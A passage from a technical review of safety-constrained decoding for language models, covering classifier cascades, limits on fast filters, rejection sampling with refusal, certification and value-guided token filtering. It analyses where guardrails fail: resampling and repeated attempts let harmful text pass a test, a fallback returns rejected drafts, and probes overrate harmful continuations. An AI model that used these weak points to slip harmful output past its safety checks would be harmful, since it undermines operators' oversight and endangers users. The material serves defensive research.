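A false alarm in the first stage only sends the exchange to the second stage, so developers can set the first stage's threshold low. Any harmful text the first stage misses gets through the whole system, because the second stage never checks it. When an exchange does reach the second stage, the production system combines the probe's score with the second classifier's. Their errors overlap less than those of two separate classifiers, and the combination performed better than either test alone.

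The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's summary suggests. Its 87% drop is from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured from the first-generation system in the 2026 comparison, and the production system refused slightly more queries than the two intermediate ones. The breach rates are based on few events. Testers found 13 serious breaches in 695,000 attempts on the first generation and one in 198,000 on the production system. If the production system had been no better than the first, testers would have found about four breaches on average, with about a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none.

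Other developers use similar designs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system in which a quick classifier identifies sensitive topics and a more compute-intensive test runs only where necessary. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces cascades to 2001 work on detecting objects in images, where a first layer that needed little compute discarded most candidates. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra in external deployment and acknowledges that this takes significant compute, without giving a percentage.

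Not every model launches with a refusal rate of a few hundredths of a percent. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When the classifier triggers, a less capable model answers instead, so a false reject gives the user a weaker answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced a retrained classifier that reduced these diversions by about 85% in testing. The company gave no corresponding figure for false accepts, saying only that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use biology. Anthropic also keeps what it calls a safety margin, meaning that its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. It chose a wider margin for cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.1, which has stronger hacking skills.

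Such changes matter to anyone who certifies a decoder, because a measured error rate applies only to one test, one threshold and one model. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* calls scores measured with the classifiers on a moving target, since Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. Error rates can also change when the test stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes that kept the same threshold while developers updated the underlying model. The false-reject rate changed although the AUROC hardly did. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

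A test also protects only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that a gap in Anthropic's coverage left 133 million exchanges without the bioweapon classifiers.

### Filters much weaker than the model they guard

Fast tests also have a theoretical limit. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. This is because recognizing some harmful content takes a long computation, which the model has time to run and the filter doesn't.

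The theorem assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and can't inspect its weights, though the filter's developers may query the model while training it. The filter must also let innocent prompts through, and these must be varied. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve. Cryptographers believe that such puzzles exist but have not proved it. The model in the proof is also purpose-built. Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue by analogy that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real ones. The theorem gives no estimate of how much harmful text from ordinary models would be this hard to recognise.

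The main theorem does not settle whether filters about as strong as the model must fail. Two further theorems cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, but they assume the model holds a cryptographic key that lets it cooperate with malicious users. A fourth theorem covers tests on responses, even tests with more computing time than the model, but it uses a specially constructed measure of harm. None of these results shows that a strong filter must fail on ordinary harmful text. Probes fall outside the main theorem's assumptions because they read the model's internal activations.

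Ball and colleagues also question the point of a filter as powerful as the model, since its owner could use it in place of the model and would still have to make sure the filter was safe. A more immediate obstacle for a builder is that a separate test of equal size can take about as much compute as writing the response. Self-assessment avoids most of that extra compute by having the model judge its own output. In Ball and colleagues' setting, however, the model is the untrusted part, so its judgment isn't an independent check.

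## Checking whole responses: resample or refuse

A decoder can enforce a safety test without changing how the model writes. It lets the base model finish a response, runs the test on the complete text, and returns the text only if it passes. If the text fails, the decoder can draw another response or refuse. Drawing again lets it answer more requests, but with a hostile prompt, each new draw is another chance for harmful text to pass the test.

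### Rejection sampling and its proof

Rejection sampling takes three steps:

1. Draw a complete response from the base model.
2. Run the safety test on it.
3. Return the response if it passes. Otherwise discard it and go back to step 1.

Write A for the accepted set, so that the acceptance rate q is the base model's total probability of A. To return a particular response y from A on the nth draw, the decoder must first reject n − 1 draws, which happens with probability (1 − q)^(n−1), and then draw y. Adding up over all n gives

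probability of returning y = p(y|x) × [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …] = p(y|x) / q

The series in brackets sums to 1/q, so the result is the base model truncated to A. Accepted responses therefore keep their original proportions. Decoding doesn't require knowing q or calculating any probabilities.

A similar argument gives the average number of draws, L. The decoder makes one draw, and with probability 1 − q the test rejects the response and the decoder starts again. So L = 1 + (1 − q)L, which gives L = 1/q. If the test passes one response in ten, the decoder makes ten draws on average.

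In practice, operators cap the number of draws at some budget N. The chance that all N fail is (1 − q)^N. The cap removes the later terms of the series, which multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, 1 − (1 − q)^N. It therefore changes how often the decoder finds an answer but not the relative probabilities of the answers.

The proof requires independent draws. At a temperature near zero the model writes almost the same text every time, so repeated draws gain little. Drawing several responses in parallel saves time, but returning the first passing response to finish favours short ones. Choosing at random among the passing responses avoids this bias.

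### Abstaining when every draw fails

When all N draws fail the test, a decoder that abstains returns a fixed refusal. The user therefore sees either the refusal or a response that passed the test, so the hard constraint holds for any N, even N = 1.

When all N draws fail the test, some decoders instead return the rejected draw with the best safety score. This breaks the hard constraint, because the probability of returning text that failed the test is then (1 − q)^N, which is above zero for any finite N unless q = 1. Fallbacks also happen mostly on prompts where the base model rarely writes anything acceptable, so even the best-scoring draw is often bad. Handing the request to another model keeps the constraint only if that model's answer must also pass the test.

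### Ordinary and hostile prompts

Suppose a test passes 5% of harmful text and blocks 2% of safe text. On an ordinary prompt, where 1% of the base model's responses are harmful, the acceptance rate is

q = 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9707

The contamination is 0.0005 / 0.9707, so about 0.05% of accepted responses are harmful. The decoder needs 1.03 draws on average.

Now suppose a user finds a prompt that makes 90% of responses harmful. The acceptance rate falls to 0.045 + 0.098 = 0.143. Resampling until something passes takes about seven draws and returns harmful text 31% of the time (0.045 / 0.143). Refusing at the first rejection returns harmful text 4.5% of the time but refuses about 86% of requests.

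| Draws allowed | Harmful text returned, hostile prompt | Safe text returned, hostile prompt | Refused, hostile prompt | Refused, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 9.8% | 85.7% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 18.2% | 73.4% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 31.6% | 53.9% | under 0.0001% |
| 8 | 22.3% | 48.6% | 29.1% | practically 0 |
| No limit | 31.5% | 68.5% | 0 | 0 |

If the decoder draws one response and refuses when it fails the test, the probability of returning a harmful response is at most 5%, the test's false-accept rate, for any prompt. This bound doesn't hold if the decoder resamples until a response passes. For a prompt that makes 99% of responses harmful, 83% of the responses the decoder returns are harmful.

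Falling back to the highest-scoring rejected draw when none passes the check increases harm. With eight draws on the hostile prompt, no draw passes for 29% of requests. More than 99% of rejected draws are harmful, so all eight are harmful in 98% of those requests. Even if the score always picked a safe draw when one existed, the fallback would raise the share of requests that return a harmful response from 22% to about 51%.

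On ordinary prompts, a second draw removes almost all refusals and barely affects harm. But each rejection makes it more likely that the prompt is hostile. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is hostile and the rest are ordinary. The chance that a prompt is hostile is then about 3% after one rejection, 46% after two, and 96% after three. In this example, a budget of two or three draws is a reasonable compromise, because further draws would mostly help attackers.

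The example assumes that the test's error rates are the same for every prompt. A real test might block most safe answers to questions about ransomware, and resampling would then recover few of them. An attacker might also find a phrasing of harmful text that passes far more than 5% of the time.

Refusing at the first rejection protects only against a single attempt. A user who sends the same hostile prompt ten times has a 37% chance of getting harmful text at least once, and one who resends it until the decoder answers has a 31% chance, the same as with resampling. An operator who relies on refusals must therefore also limit repeated attempts.

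### How each extra draw loosens a safety bound

With a budget of N draws, the probability of returning harmful text is at most N times the probability that a single draw is both harmful and accepted. On the hostile prompt with eight draws, this bound is 36%, while the actual rate is 22%. When the single-draw probability is very small, multiplying it by eight may matter little. Two methods that cap the number of draws and then abstain depend on this.

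Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, address chatbots that should stay on one subject. Their method, VALID, uses a small guide model, G, trained only on text about that subject. The decoder accepts a response if the main model's probability for it is at most 2^k times G's probability per token, where the operator chooses k. After N failures it abstains. For every prompt,

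probability of returning y ≤ N × 2^(k × length of y) × G(y)

The proof adds up the probability of returning y across the draws. Each draw can return y with probability at most p(y|x), and the acceptance rule limits p(y|x) to 2^(k × length) × G(y). The guide model does not take the prompt as input, so no prompt can loosen this bound. This is an advantage over the test in the example, whose contamination rises with the harmful mass.

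Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions with Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024, and a guide model with 184 million parameters. With one draw, they could certify that no off-topic answer in their test data had a probability above 1 in 100,000, but the system blocked 15% of legitimate answers. Allowing five draws roughly halved that share. Ten draws would loosen the bound only tenfold. Certification lowered the system's score on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, from 73.4% to 66.7%. A bound of 1 in 10 billion lowered it to 47.7%.

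The certificate bounds the probability of each off-topic response separately. There are far too many such responses for the bounds to add up to a useful limit on their total probability. Emde and colleagues also point out that the guide model can accept bad answers because it doesn't see the prompt. For example, "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns, but the guide model would also accept it as advice on how often to shower.

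Some harms can't be detected by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. For these cases, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) replaces the safety test with a comparison between models. In each round, the sampler draws a response from one of several models chosen at random and computes its probability under every model. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them, where s is the number of models the operator assumes to be safe. A response that is likely under only one model is therefore rarely accepted. After N failed rounds, the sampler abstains.

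With N rounds of sampling, the probability of harm is at most N times the average for the s safest models, whichever models those are. If two of three models are safe and their distributions overlap by at least 20%, the sampler abstains with probability at most 0.9^N, which is about 35% for ten rounds. In a small experiment with 30 image prompts and one model that hid credit-card numbers in its images, the sampler never returned a tampered image. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four.

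Kalai and colleagues warn that the output distributions of language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially as the text gets longer. The sampler would then almost always abstain on long answers. It also does little to stop jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training), because many of them work on several models at once.

### Harm against budget in experiments

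Dutt and colleagues measured how much harm remains as a filter's budget grows. They used cybersecurity prompts written to sound innocent and prompts from the unsafe part of PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. They compared three main filters with budgets of 1, 4, 16 and 64 queries to the model per prompt:

- The black-box filter draws several responses and returns the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score.
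- The white-box-inspired filter also takes account of length and signs of confidence.
- The statistical-query filter spends part of its budget estimating typical risk scores, then accepts a response that falls below a threshold.

The black-box filter usually did best. These are its rates of harmful output:

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 42% | 28% | 26% |
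| Nemotron-Super, 70 billion | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 24% | 12% | 9% |

The other two filters produced similar curves, one to four percentage points higher. A fourth filter, which added pattern detection and a self-critique step, also left some harm at every budget. Dutt and colleagues conclude that harm falls, then levels off above zero at what they call a harm floor.

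The table only partly supports a plateau. Between 16 and 64 queries, the rate fell by two or three points for every model and filter, which for the largest model was a quarter of the remaining harm. But the three filters differed by up to three points even with a single query, when each had only one response to return. Changes this small are hard to tell from noise, so the data can't show whether the curve has levelled off.

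The black-box filter also has to return one of its 16 draws, even when all of them are harmful, so it can violate a hard constraint. If the largest model produced harmful text 24% of the time on every prompt, and the risk score always ranked a safe response above a harmful one, the filter would return harmful text only when all 16 draws were harmful, about once in eight billion requests. The measured rate of harmful responses was 12%, so either some prompts produce harmful text on nearly every draw, or the risk score often doesn't match the harm label. In the first case, a filter that could abstain would refuse instead.

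The harm label is uncertain. A fixed rule marks a response as harmful if it contains signals such as step-by-step instructions or exploit terminology, unless it also contains a strong refusal. The rule may mislabel an ordinary security lesson as harmful, particularly when the prompt asks for one, and it may miss harm phrased in other words, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the measured one. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that they used no human evaluation and that their floors are not definitive lower bounds.

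Their theoretical claim, that every filter with a fixed budget leaves some harm, also needs the condition that the filter must return one of its draws. A filter that always refuses returns no harmful text and makes no queries. If the filter can't refuse, some chance of harm remains at any fixed budget, because all the draws may be harmful. With a perfect test, that chance shrinks towards zero as the budget grows, provided that the prompt leaves the base model some chance of answering safely. If the test sometimes accepts harmful text, the chance of harm stays above a fixed level however large the budget.

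### A trained proposal with a final check

If q is very small, resampling from the base model takes too many draws. The decoder can instead draw from a model trained to produce acceptable responses, called the proposal, and still check every response. Kim and colleagues call this combination GUARD. A poorly trained proposal requires more draws or distorts the mix of responses, but the check still enforces the constraint exactly.

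The target is the base model truncated to the accepted set, p_A. Let p′ be the proposal, q′ its acceptance rate, and g′ the distribution of what the decoder returns. By the proof above, g′ equals p′/q′ on accepted responses. Substituting this into the KL divergence gives

KL(p_A‖p′) = KL(p_A‖g′) − log q′

The first term on the right measures how far the returned answers are from the target, and the second grows as acceptable draws become rarer. Neither term can be negative, so training that reduces the left side limits both.

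Kim and colleagues tried three ways of making a proposal. Prompting the base model to satisfy the constraint takes no training. Supervised fine-tuning on the base model's passing responses has few examples to learn from when q is small. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) draws from the current proposal and weights each training example by its target probability divided by its proposal probability. Rejected responses get zero weight, but as the proposal improves, more of its draws pass and become useful for training. They got the best results with a warm start, first fine-tuning the model on passing responses to a prompt that asked for the constraint, then switching to DPG.

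They tested the approach on two constraints that the base model rarely meets, using small models from 2024 or earlier:

| Task | Base model's acceptance rate | Trained proposal's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B writes 30 tokens containing "amazing" | 0.23%, or 1 in 435 | 41.6%, or 1 in 2.4 |
| GPT-2 gives a sad story a very positive last sentence | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 | 30.6%, or 1 in 3.3 |

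On the first task, training used 800,000 sampled responses. Counting draws alone, that investment pays off after the decoder has returned about 1,850 answers.

The returned answers diverged from the target by 0.633 on the first task. Forcing "amazing" in as the last token whenever it had not yet appeared made every text meet the constraint, but the divergence was 6.06. That is almost the same as the base model's divergence from the target, −log 0.0023 = 6.07, because texts that use the word naturally remain as rare as before. Prompting alone raised the acceptance rate but produced less varied texts, with "amazing" usually near the beginning.

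Quasi-rejection sampling can use extra draws to correct some of the distortion that training leaves. It discards failing responses and also some of the passing ones that the proposal produces too often. Starting from a deliberately poor proposal, Kim and colleagues needed 1.36 times as many draws to halve an approximate measure of the divergence, and almost ten times as many to cut it to a tenth.

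Training a proposal has a safety drawback that these tasks didn't measure, because it rewards any response that passes the test, including false accepts. Suppose the proposal exactly matched the truncated base model on the hostile prompt. Every draw would pass, so one draw would be enough instead of seven, but 31% of the draws would be harmful. Refusing at the first rejection would no longer limit harmful responses to 4.5%, because there would be no rejections.

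The experiments also give little evidence about unfamiliar prompts, since the word task used no prompt and the story task used five openings. An attacker can choose a prompt unlike anything in training, and on such a prompt the proposal may be no more likely than the base model to write something acceptable. The final check would still block any response the test flags as harmful, and the decoder would again have to resample or refuse.

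## Blocking unsafe continuations token by token

A decoder that checks only finished responses generates every rejected draft in full, even when the draft turns harmful in its first sentence. Applying the constraint at every token can avoid much of that work, but the decoder then has to predict which tokens will lead to safe endings.

### Masking and the distortion it causes

Decoders that enforce a format already work token by token. For JSON, a parser determines which tokens could still lead to a valid document, and the decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. This is called masking. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that any text finished under such a mask is valid, but notes that masking does not in general sample from the base model's distribution over valid texts.

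Suppose a response has two tokens, and the first is a or b with equal probability. After a, the ending is harmful with probability 99%, and after b it is always safe. The mask blocks neither first token, because both can still lead to a safe response. If the decoder samples a, the mask then removes the harmful endings, which raises the probability of a safe ending from 1% to 100%. Half of all responses therefore begin with a, compared with 0.005 / 0.505, or about 1%, in the truncated distribution p_S.

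According to *AdapTrack* (2025), any two valid texts should keep the ratio of their probabilities under the base model. Masking breaks this criterion. In the example, safe responses that begin with a are 100 times less likely under the base model than those that begin with b, but masking makes them equally likely. The masked output has a KL divergence of 2.30 from the base model, compared with 0.68 for p_S. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) shows the same effect with 17 valid strings to which the model assigns equal probability. Each should have a probability of 1/17, but masking makes their probabilities unequal.

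The distortion can be severe for safety rules, because almost any opening can still lead to a harmless answer. A mask would let a reply to a dangerous request begin with "Sure, here is how", no matter how rarely the base model finishes that sentence harmlessly. The decoder would then have to force the text into one of those rare safe endings, which may read oddly or fail to answer the question.

### The exact token rule

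To sample from p_S, the decoder has to take account of how likely each token is to end well. This probability is the value V. Write V₀ for its level before the response begins, which equals p(S|x), and V_t for its level after t tokens. Among all the ways the base model could finish a text safely, the share that continues with token y_t is the probability of writing y_t and then finishing safely, divided by the probability of finishing safely at all:

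p_S(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) = p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) × V_t / V_{t−1}

The decoder multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of V after the token to V before it. The new probabilities already sum to 1, because V before a token is the average of V after it, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, so the ratios multiply to V_T / V₀. V_T is 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one, and V₀ is p(S|x). The response's new probability is therefore p(y|x) / p(S|x) if it is safe and zero otherwise, which is the definition of p_S. In the two-token example, token a gets 0.5 × 0.01 / 0.505, or about 1%.

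Let W be the average of exp(β × reward) over the base model's possible endings, counting harmful endings as zero. Replacing V with W in the same rule gives exactly the target that combines the hard constraint with the reward tilt.

V is hard to compute. *GrammarRL* (2026) calls the exact calculation generally impractical even for grammars, where checking a finished text is easy. A decoder could estimate V by sampling many completions of each candidate from the base model. With 10 candidates per token, 100 completions per candidate and a 300-token response, that takes 300,000 completions. Even then, if the true V is 1%, there is a 37% chance that all 100 completions are harmful and the estimate is zero. *GenARM* (2024) also notes that generating full responses at every token makes decoding much slower.

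Most methods therefore train a small model to predict V. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) describes two ways to train one. The simpler way samples responses from the base model and labels every prefix of a response with that response's final score. The other trains the predictor to match the average of its own predictions one token later, which requires the base model's next-token probabilities during training. The predictor's design also affects speed. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) explains that a predictor that takes a text plus one candidate token needs a separate pass for each candidate, while one that takes only the text can score all candidates in a single pass.

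### Value-filtered decoding

Einbinder and colleagues use V as a threshold instead of a multiplier. The operator chooses a number c between 0 and 1, and the decoder may write only tokens after which V is at least c:

p_c(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) = p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) × 1{V_t ≥ c} / Z_c

Z_c is the total base probability of the tokens that pass. For a single token, the divergence from the base model is log(1/Z_c), the minimum possible under this rule. Over whole responses, however, the closest safe distribution is p_S. For example, if two tokens are equally likely and have V = 0.6 and V = 1, a filter with c = 0.5 leaves them equally likely, while the exact rule gives them probabilities of 37.5% and 62.5%.

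The threshold c determines how early the filter acts. With c just above zero, the filter blocks a token only when almost no safe ending remains, so it behaves like a mask. In the two-token example, any c above 0.01 blocks token a, so every response begins with b. The divergence from the base model is then 0.69, slightly more than the minimum of 0.68.

The decoder doesn't calculate Z_c. It applies rejection sampling to single tokens:

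1. Draw a token from the base model and estimate V for the text including that token.
2. If the estimate is at least c, keep the token and move on to the next position.
3. Otherwise, try further draws, up to K candidates in all, and keep the first that passes.
4. If all K fail, keep the candidate with the highest estimate.

Any token accepted in step 2 or 3 is an exact sample from the filtered distribution. Step 4, the fallback, returns a token that has failed the test. If the tokens that pass the test together have 5% of the base probability, 40 candidates all fail 13% of the time.

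To estimate V, the team trained a three-layer probe on the base model's activations at the latest token. For each dataset, they drew 16 or 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts and used the language model Llama-3.1-8B to classify each response as safe or unsafe. Every token in a response received that response's label. Because the probe's input is the activations after the candidate token, each rejected candidate requires an extra pass through the base model. The team's code first draws one candidate and draws the other K − 1 only if the first fails, so most tokens need no extra pass.

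### Soft alternatives to the filter

Earlier decoders use V to make tokens more or less likely without excluding any. Controlled Decoding multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV), where λ sets the strength of the tilt. In the version that Einbinder and colleagues tested, it draws K tokens from the base model, reweights them this way and samples one. CARDS aims for the same kind of tilt through rejection sampling. It always accepts a candidate whose score reaches a target, and the probability of acceptance falls exponentially as the score drops further below the target. The target rises as the response gets longer. ARGS takes the K most probable tokens, adds w × V to each probability and always picks the token with the highest total.

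The table compares these rules on three invented tokens with base probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Rule | Token A, V = 0.10 | Token B, V = 0.60 | Token C, V = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, or masking | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Exact rule | 18% | 54% | 28% |
| Filter, c = 0.5 | 0 | 75% | 25% |
| Tilt, λ = 2 | 31% | 42% | 28% |
| Tilt, λ = 10 | 0.1% | 8% | 92% |
| Added score, w = 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
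| Added score, w = 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

No single λ reproduces the exact rule, which multiplies by V rather than by an exponential of V. A weak tilt leaves the risky token A common, while a tilt strong enough to nearly eliminate A also suppresses B, the token the exact rule would choose most often. With the added score, the choice switches from A to C when w passes about 0.59 and is never B. The filter blocks A entirely, even though one in ten of its endings is safe, and doesn't distinguish between B and C.

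These decoders can also use a score other than V. ARGS runs an ordinary reward model on unfinished text, but *GenARM* points out that such models learn from whole responses and score fragments inaccurately. Einbinder and colleagues used the same probe for every method, so their experiments compare the decision rules, not score quality.

### What the true V would guarantee

If the decoder knew V exactly and V were at least c before the response began, the filter would never run out of permitted tokens, and every finished response would be safe. V before a token is the average of V after it, so whenever V is at least c, at least one next token keeps it there. When the response is complete, V is either 0 or 1. Since the last token also had to pass the filter, V must be 1, which means the response is safe.

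This is stronger than the paper's claim that, after each token, the filtered decoder's probability of finishing safely is at least c and at least the base model's. The stronger result follows from the same definitions if c is above zero and V accounts for any length limit that might cut off the response.

On a hostile prompt, V may start at a value V₀ below c. By Markov's inequality, the tokens that pass then have a total probability of at most V₀/c. If only 10% of the base model's responses are safe and c is 0.7, at most about 14% of first draws pass. There may be none that pass, for example when every likely opening leaves the odds of harm unchanged. If no token passes, the decoder must abstain or use a lower threshold.

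Even with the true V and a start at or above c, a limited sample of candidates can miss every token that meets the threshold. Suppose V and c are both 0.5, and one token with a probability of 0.1% leads to certain safety while the others have V = 0.4995. Then 40 draws miss the passing token 96% of the time, and the fallback selects a token below the threshold. If this happens at the last token, the fallback can complete a harmful response.

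### What changes when V is an estimate

A probe's estimate for a prefix can differ from the average of its estimates after the next token, weighted by the model's probabilities. It can be above c for the prefix but below c for every continuation, so the decoder can reach a dead end that the true V rules out. The estimate also doesn't become 0 or 1 when the response ends, so a finished harmful response can score 0.8 and pass. Responses are then no longer guaranteed to be safe, even if the decoder never uses the fallback.

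Einbinder and colleagues' probes separated safe from unsafe responses well, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.96 at each stage of the response. Their scores were less accurate as probabilities, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed rates of safety) between 13 and 20 percentage points. The training loss gives extra weight to unsafe responses because they are rare, which probably contributes to this error. In the first quarter of BeaverTails responses, a cutoff of 0.5 caught only 53% of the unsafe ones.

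Filtering can also lead the decoder into text that was rare in the probe's training data. Liu, Li and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, attribute much of the inaccuracy of value-guided methods to training only on samples from the base model, which cover a narrow part of what a guided decoder might write. As with whole responses, extra draws give harmful text more chances to pass, and the fallback favours any candidate that the probe overrates.

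In one of the paper's examples of these failures, the base model was asked about Molotov cocktails, refused, and suggested legal alternatives. The filtered model began with the same refusal but then described what the weapon contains. A builder who needs a hard constraint could replace the fallback with abstention and use the filtered model to propose responses, testing each finished response before returning it.

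A threshold is unaffected by errors in V that don't push a token across it, but an error that does can change the output more than a tilt would. Suppose the probe's scores for the three tokens in the table may be off by up to 0.05. No token is that close to c = 0.5, so the filter's output doesn't change, while the tilt with λ = 2 can move up to 5% of the probability to other tokens. If the error can reach 0.15, the probe may score B at 0.45. The filter would then block B and always write C, moving 75% of the probability, while the tilt would move at most 15%. A stronger tilt is more sensitive to the same error, which could move up to 64% of the probability with λ = 10.

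Einbinder and colleagues also prove that, under a particular pattern of errors, the filter picks tokens with a higher average V than a tilt does. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the tilt in that comparison only has to raise the average V to c, while the filter requires every token to reach c. The filter would usually have the higher average even without errors.

### A bound on needless interventions

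A filter can also interfere with a response that would have ended safely, because V may dip below c and then recover. Einbinder and colleagues limit how often this happens. Let p be the probability that the base model answers a given prompt safely, which is the prompt's V₀. Among base-model responses that end safely, the share in which V ever falls below c is at most

c / (1 − c) × the average of (1 − p) / p over prompts

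The proof tracks the odds of harm, (1 − V)/V, divided by their initial value. For responses that end safely, this ratio starts at 1 and stays constant on average as the text grows. Because the ratio is never negative, by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches a level L is at most 1/L. V falls below c exactly when the ratio exceeds (1 − c)/c × p/(1 − p), so the reciprocal of this threshold is the bound for one prompt. Averaging over prompts gives the full result.

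| Base safety rate p, same for every prompt | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.4% | 1% | 2.4% | 9% |
| 95% | 2.3% | 5.3% | 12% | 47% |
| 80% | 11% | 25% | 58% | no limit |

For a single prompt, the bound is vacuous once c reaches p, so it gives no guarantee on prompts that the base model usually answers harmfully. The bound can also be very loose. In the two-token example with c = 0.5, it is 98%, although only 1% of safe responses begin with a and trigger the filter.

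### Calibrating the threshold

The proof requires the true V, but the probe only estimates it, so the team sets c with conformal risk control, a statistical method that chooses a threshold from labelled examples without assuming that the scores are accurate. They sample responses to new prompts from the base model, keep those that the judge labels safe, and record the lowest estimate of V in each. The filter would have interfered with a response exactly when its lowest estimate is below c.

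The operator then chooses α, the largest acceptable rate of needless interventions, and the method sets c as high as that rate allows. With about 860 safe examples and α = 5%, c is the 43rd lowest minimum, so 42 of them would have triggered the filter. If new safe responses come from the same source as the calibration examples, the probability of interfering with one is at most α, averaged over the random choice of calibration set.

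This guarantee holds however poor the probe is, but it doesn't limit harm. The calibration set contains no harmful responses, so it can't be used to estimate how many the filter would stop. A probe that produced random numbers would meet the same guarantee while blocking harmful and harmless text alike. A better probe allows a higher threshold for the same α, which should prevent more harm, but the operator has to measure that separately.

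### Results on small models

Einbinder and colleagues list three base models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 4 E4B) and three prompt datasets (HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails). Every result for which the paper identifies the base model uses Mistral-7B, a model from 2024. They used Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether the responses were harmless and helpful.

The table shows the effect of α on HH-RLHF with K = 40. Without steering, 84% of Mistral's responses were harmless.

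| α | Harmless | Helpful | Identical to the base model's response | Fallback rate | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83% | 0.5% | 69 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 64% | 1.5% | 65 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44% | 4.5% | 62 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31% | 9.5% | 57 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 13% | 68% | 45 |

At α = 5%, the setting that best preserves ordinary answers, the filter had no measurable effect on safety. The same was true on BeaverTails, where harmlessness was 86.5%, compared with 86% for the base model. Safety improved at settings that let the filter disturb a quarter or more of safe responses. The team advises against α = 85% because it does little to preserve the base model's behaviour. Changing K between 10 and 80 had no clear effect on harmlessness or helpfulness.

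Part of the fall in helpfulness is intended. Under the judge's instructions, complying with an unethical request counts as helpful and refusing counts as unhelpful, so an answer that stops explaining a crime is no longer marked helpful.

In another test, the team added random noise to the probe's score at every token. They compared the filter with Controlled Decoding at λ = 0.2, using α = 45% for HH-RLHF, 85% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 65% for BeaverTails. The table gives the share of harmless responses. The noise level shown has the same standard deviation as the score within a response.

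| Dataset | Base model | Filter | Filter with noise | Tilt | Tilt with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 92.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 85.0% | 79.5% | 82.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 89.0% | 88.5% | 90.0% |

Across five noise levels, including none, the filter was safer than the tilt in 14 of 15 comparisons. The team reads this as evidence of robustness, but the filter was already safer without noise, and on two of the three datasets it lost more safety to noise than the tilt did. A tilt with λ = 0.2 changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 1.22, so it depends little on the score, noisy or not. The standard errors, about two to three percentage points, also make many of the smaller differences uncertain.

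The filter's clearest advantage was that its answers stayed closer to the base model's than those of ARGS, CARDS and Controlled Decoding. It changes a response only when a token fails its check, while the other three methods changed every response. The evidence on helpfulness is weaker. In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Einbinder and colleagues claimed the best balance of safety and helpfulness at every setting. In the later version, they describe the balance as comparable to that of the other methods and sometimes better, and they report no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

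All the safety figures depend on one small judge, which also labelled the probe's training data. If the judge tends to miss some kind of harm, the probe learns to pass it and the evaluation counts the result as safe. The judge's labels matched the team's own on 91.4% of 280 examples, which is a useful check, but the 8.6% disagreement is about as large as the safety gains on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails.

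An appendix chart shows the four steering methods decoding at similar speeds, though the filter and CARDS slow down at stronger settings. On HH-RLHF, the filter's speed fell by 35% between α = 5% and α = 85%. The chart leaves out unsteered decoding, so it doesn't show how much adding the filter slows decoding. The team's separate implementation in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, was faster but also slowed as K increased.

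*value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)*, the model card for a public version of the probe, gives results on 2,178 harder prompts from HH-RLHF. With eight candidates per token and a threshold equivalent to V ≥ 0.7, the filter reduced the share of unsafe responses from 46.2% to 35.9%, but the average score from a separate helpfulness model fell from 0.532 to 0.466. The card also reports that at a conformally calibrated threshold, equivalent to V of about 0.2, the filter barely intervenes and the unsafe rate stays close to the base model's.

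## Keeping several drafts and rolling back from dead ends

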